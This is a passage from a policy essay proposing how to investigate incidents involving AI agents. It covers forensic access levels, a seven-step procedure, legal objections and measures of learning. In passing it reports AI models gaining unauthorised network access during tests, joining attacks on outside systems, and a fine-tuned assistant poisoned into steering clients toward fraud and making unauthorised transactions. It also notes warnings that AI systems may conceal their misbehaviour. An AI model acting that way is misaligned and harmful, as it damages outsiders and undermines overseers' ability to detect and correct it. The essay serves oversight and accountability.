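For a deeper investigation, the developer could retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

Running the models matters because a harmful action doesn't show why the model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating such behaviour, argues that a model may do something bad for benign reasons, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying cases have mostly found such reasons. After replaying Mythos 5, Anthropic moved to a less benign explanation. Researchers could not have reached either result from transcripts alone.

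METR evaluates models, so its plan is naturally mostly about them. Its questions, as The Decoder reports them, cover safeguards but not who agreed that a test would be offline or why staff let a test continue after an alert. In the invented clinic case, researchers could use all this access to fully explain why the chatbot believed a forged note without asking why one key opened 400,000 records.

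### What different investigators can see

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access, which usually only the developer has, includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers logs, instructions, retrieved documents and records of the tools the model used, which a deployer can normally collect. An investigator with black-box access, which is where regulators often start, sees only the system's inputs and outputs and has to ask for anything else.

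In their running example, a financial advisory firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three investigators examine the same incident.

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | White-box | Someone had poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model | High |
| Advisory firm | Grey-box | The retrieved document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
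| Regulator | Black-box | The behaviour is systematic, but could come from the model or from its inputs | Low |

The provider has also updated the model since the incident, so the regulator can't test the version that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a time-stamped record that links each observed behaviour to the exact model version, settings and documents that produced it. There is no standard way to produce such a record yet.

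The paper doesn't discuss another problem with the example, which is that the most confident finding comes from a company with a lot to lose. If the policy checks ran as configured and an unauthorised transaction still got through, somebody had configured them badly. That may well have been the advisory firm, whose finding resembles the clinic vendor's claim that its tool "worked as documented". In its final report, the firm grades its confidence in the poisoned training examples, the deployment pathway and the observed behaviour, but does not list the checks as a failed control, even though strong evidence for one cause doesn't rule out others.

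Evidence also disappears at different speeds. The contents of a chip's memory may vanish within a single request, and the text the model received is usually lost unless someone logs it. Weights and training data last much longer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the affected party to get. They recommend collecting the most fragile evidence first, though they haven't tested their procedure on a set of real investigations.

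### A procedure in seven steps

Several parts of the procedure below come from these proposals or from the NTSB. The others are inferences from the cases. Nobody has tried the whole procedure on an AI incident.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Every party stops deleting logs, transcripts, settings, contracts and messages, and the developer keeps a copy of the exact model. The forensics paper and the federal guidance both call for preserving evidence. METR warns that AI systems may start covering up their misbehaviour, so the logs should be somewhere the agents can't change them.
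2. **Build one joint timeline.** The investigator combines the parties' records to show what happened, who noticed and who told whom. The federal guidance asks companies to reconstruct what their agents did. Doing this across several companies is an inference from the Ticketmaster and Fireworks cases.
3. **Have each party list its own failed controls.** Each company names the controls within its power that failed or were missing, before it sees the other lists or blames anyone else. This is an inference from the test applied to the clinics' chatbot.
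4. **Let the investigator set the scope.** The investigator decides which people, periods and decisions to examine, and can widen the inquiry later. The NTSB works this way.
5. **Record disputes.** NTSB parties can already add objections to the factual notes. Each objection should also name the evidence that could settle it, which is an inference.
6. **Publish remedies with owners and dates.** NTSB recommendations name the organisation that should act. Adding a deadline for each one is an inference.
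7. **Check the remedies later.** The federal guidance wants developers to verify containment before they restart their agents. An inference from the earlier cases is that someone outside the company should check again months later, ideally by recreating the conditions that caused the failure.

Asking for the lists of failed controls is the least familiar part. In the clinic case, the vendor might write, "We issued keys that opened every record by default. A key for each patient would have contained the leak." The developer would have to mention its connector, and the clinics would have to mention their decision to install it. Because they write separately, a company risks looking evasive if it leaves out the keys and another includes them. If all three leave them out, the investigator has to find them in the configuration files.

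A company could also fill its list with trivial failures. The investigator should therefore publish its own list of failed controls at the end, next to each company's list, so that readers can see what the company left out.

### What it would have found at Irregular

None of the four developers' public accounts seems to contain the following facts.

| Step | Missing fact | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
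| Preserve evidence | How many old test records OpenAI, Meta and Google have searched | Those developers |
| Joint timeline | How many different organisations the models reached | All five companies |
| Own failed controls | Whether OpenAI, Meta and Google checked the internet connection or watched the tests | Those developers |
| Investigator's scope | What each developer and Irregular had agreed about internet access | Contracts and messages |
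| Disputes | Whether someone chose the wrong setting or the companies had different plans | Irregular's configuration history |
| Remedies | When Irregular will finish its white paper, and OpenAI and Meta their reviews | Those companies |
| Later check | Whether the new monitors would stop a model that got online again | An outside tester |

Some of these facts would take little work to establish. If each developer gave the investigator its list of affected addresses in confidence, the investigator could remove any duplicates and count the victims in an afternoon. The same timeline would show when Irregular told Google and Meta, and how long each victim waited for a warning.

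The lists of failed controls could help a company as well as embarrass it. Meta's might include "We did not confirm that the environment was offline." But it might also show that Meta had asked for confirmation and received a wrong answer, in which case Irregular would deserve more of the blame. Nobody outside the two companies can currently tell whether Meta asked.

An independently scoped inquiry would have examined the models' behaviour from the start, rather than leaving it to Anthropic's later assessment. An investigator with all the transcripts could compare how each developer's models reacted to signs that a target was real, though the comparison would mean little unless the exercises were similar.

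Anthropic came across the January incident while assembling the records, so an investigation may produce some of its findings before the investigator has read anything.

But the procedure would not have discovered the original incidents, because it starts only when somebody reports one. It would help to add a simple rule that when one customer reports an incident at a shared vendor, all the vendor's other customers search their own records for the same thing. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, so under this rule Google's search would have begun that summer, and the public might have found out before a newspaper asked.

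### Objections

Lawyers will be the first to object to the lists, because a signed statement of what a company failed to do would be very useful to anyone suing it. Hoefer makes the same point about candid incident reports in general. Without legal protection, companies would probably submit the shortest lists they could. Legislators could bar the lists from lawsuits for damages, as American law does for NTSB reports, and leave the underlying logs and messages available to the court. Victims might reasonably dislike this, but the only evidence they would lose is a document that companies would not have written without the protection.

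**Trade secrets.** An investigator may need to see training data or a vendor's designs, which would be valuable to competitors, but can do so without publishing them. For example, writing that "the connector could carry only one key per customer" explains a cause without revealing any code. The company could ask the investigator to remove a detail, but the investigator would decide, and could not leave out a contributing factor altogether. This is harder when the factor is itself the secret, such as a new training method that rewarded cheating. The investigator could then report that training contributed and that a regulator has the details, which is unsatisfying but better than leaving the factor out.

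Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The investigator can report the type of flaw immediately, tell the affected companies the details privately, and publish them once the companies have had time to repair it. The publication date needs to be fixed in advance, because otherwise a company could delay publication by saying the repair isn't finished.

Nobody can afford to investigate every strange action by every agent. METR suggests logging everything and investigating only the worst incidents. For incidents involving several parties, the threshold could include any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems. The industry seems able to afford this. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months to pay for incident investigations and its other work. But a month of answering investigators' questions could ruin a small vendor, so the developers that use it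 might have to share the cost.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. According to The Decoder, METR suggests that narrower early investigations could publish the basic facts sooner. These early reports should leave the causes open, or they will limit the later report as a company's press release might. Urgent repairs shouldn't wait for either report.

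An investigator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its findings. METR's position is especially awkward because it also evaluates models before release. It published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. There is no evidence that METR's position softened its findings. But an evaluator that tested a model before it caused an incident may have missed something, so an investigator should treat the evaluator as a party to the incident. A legal right of access would make investigators less dependent on companies' permission, as would having several organisations able to investigate.

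**Withdrawn models.** Taking a dangerous model out of service, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, is sensible, and the developer can still keep it available to investigators. Storage is cheap because a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up only about two terabytes. Running the model safely costs much more, since the investigator needs isolated computers and someone to watch them. The developer would also have to keep the software, instructions and settings, because the same weights can behave differently without them.

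### Who could hold the powers

No single body has all the powers that the procedure needs, although several have some of them.

| Power | Who could hold it | What they lack now |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports and near-misses | The EU AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, a US federal agency | Reports from vendors |
| Compel documents and testimony | State attorneys general, a new federal board | Attorneys general look for broken laws, and the board does not exist |
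| Run and test the models | The EU AI Office, NIST, Britain's AISI | NIST and AISI rely largely on developers' cooperation |
| Protect the lists from lawsuits | Congress or a state legislature | A law |
| Check the remedies | Independent auditors | A duty to test repairs from earlier incidents |

AISI could not investigate its own July incident, and a government body that runs tests will sometimes be a party to an incident. This is a good reason to separate the investigator from the testers.

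In the United States, a new federal board seems the best place for the power to compel evidence. Senator Ed Markey proposed one in September to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a joint cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Arnold and Llerena, two commentators quoted in Common Dreams, want a federal body that has subpoena power and can bring in outside experts such as METR. Such a body would have both legal access to evidence and people who know how to examine a model.

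Congress may not agree to any of this soon. Eleven AI bills had passed committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor, according to the headline of Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. At a House hearing on 2 December, members suggested that existing law may be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Existing law lets attorneys general demand records, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the causes of an incident. In the meantime, members of Congress can write letters, though these can't compel an answer. One senator asked OpenAI to say by 24 September whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see (Capitol Releases, 2026).

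Other governments may move faster. In November, Australia announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare database (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*).

Companies could put parts of the procedure in their contracts without waiting for a new law. A developer and a testing vendor could agree to keep logs for a year, give their records to the same investigator, and waive confidentiality about the causes of any incident that harms an outsider. Anthropic already asks its testers to commit to certain safety practices, so it could add these terms. A contract wouldn't bind the victims or keep what the companies disclose from being used in a lawsuit, but the companies would agree on who may see the evidence before an incident gives them a reason to disagree.

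### How to measure whether anyone learned

Incident counts are a poor measure, because a better reporting system will find more incidents. A period without incidents also proves little when they are rare, as in the example with three barriers. Anthropic first found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006. Suppose it completed another 141,006 runs with no unauthorised access. If the runs were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 3 in 141,006, half the rate first observed.

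Recreating the failure gives an answer much sooner. Twenty runs of each model would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 and the newer models in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise (about 80% against 30%). An outside tester could also test the other controls by opening a connection to a decoy network and timing how long anyone takes to notice. The company shouldn't know the date in advance.

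Comparing the companies' lists of failed controls with the investigator's findings would directly measure how defensive the companies' accounts are. If an investigator finds ten failed controls and the companies had listed four of them, the share they identified is 40%. A rising share over many investigations would suggest that companies were becoming more candid or better at finding their own mistakes. Either would help, though it would be hard to tell which had happened.

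The best measure of learning is probably whether companies that did not have the incident change their practices. Suppose the clinics' vendor has 200 other customers, and 150 of them use a single key that opens every record. If 140 still do a year after the investigator's report, the clinics have fixed their leak but almost nobody else has learned from it. The vendor could count these customers from its own records, and a regulator could ask it to publish the number.
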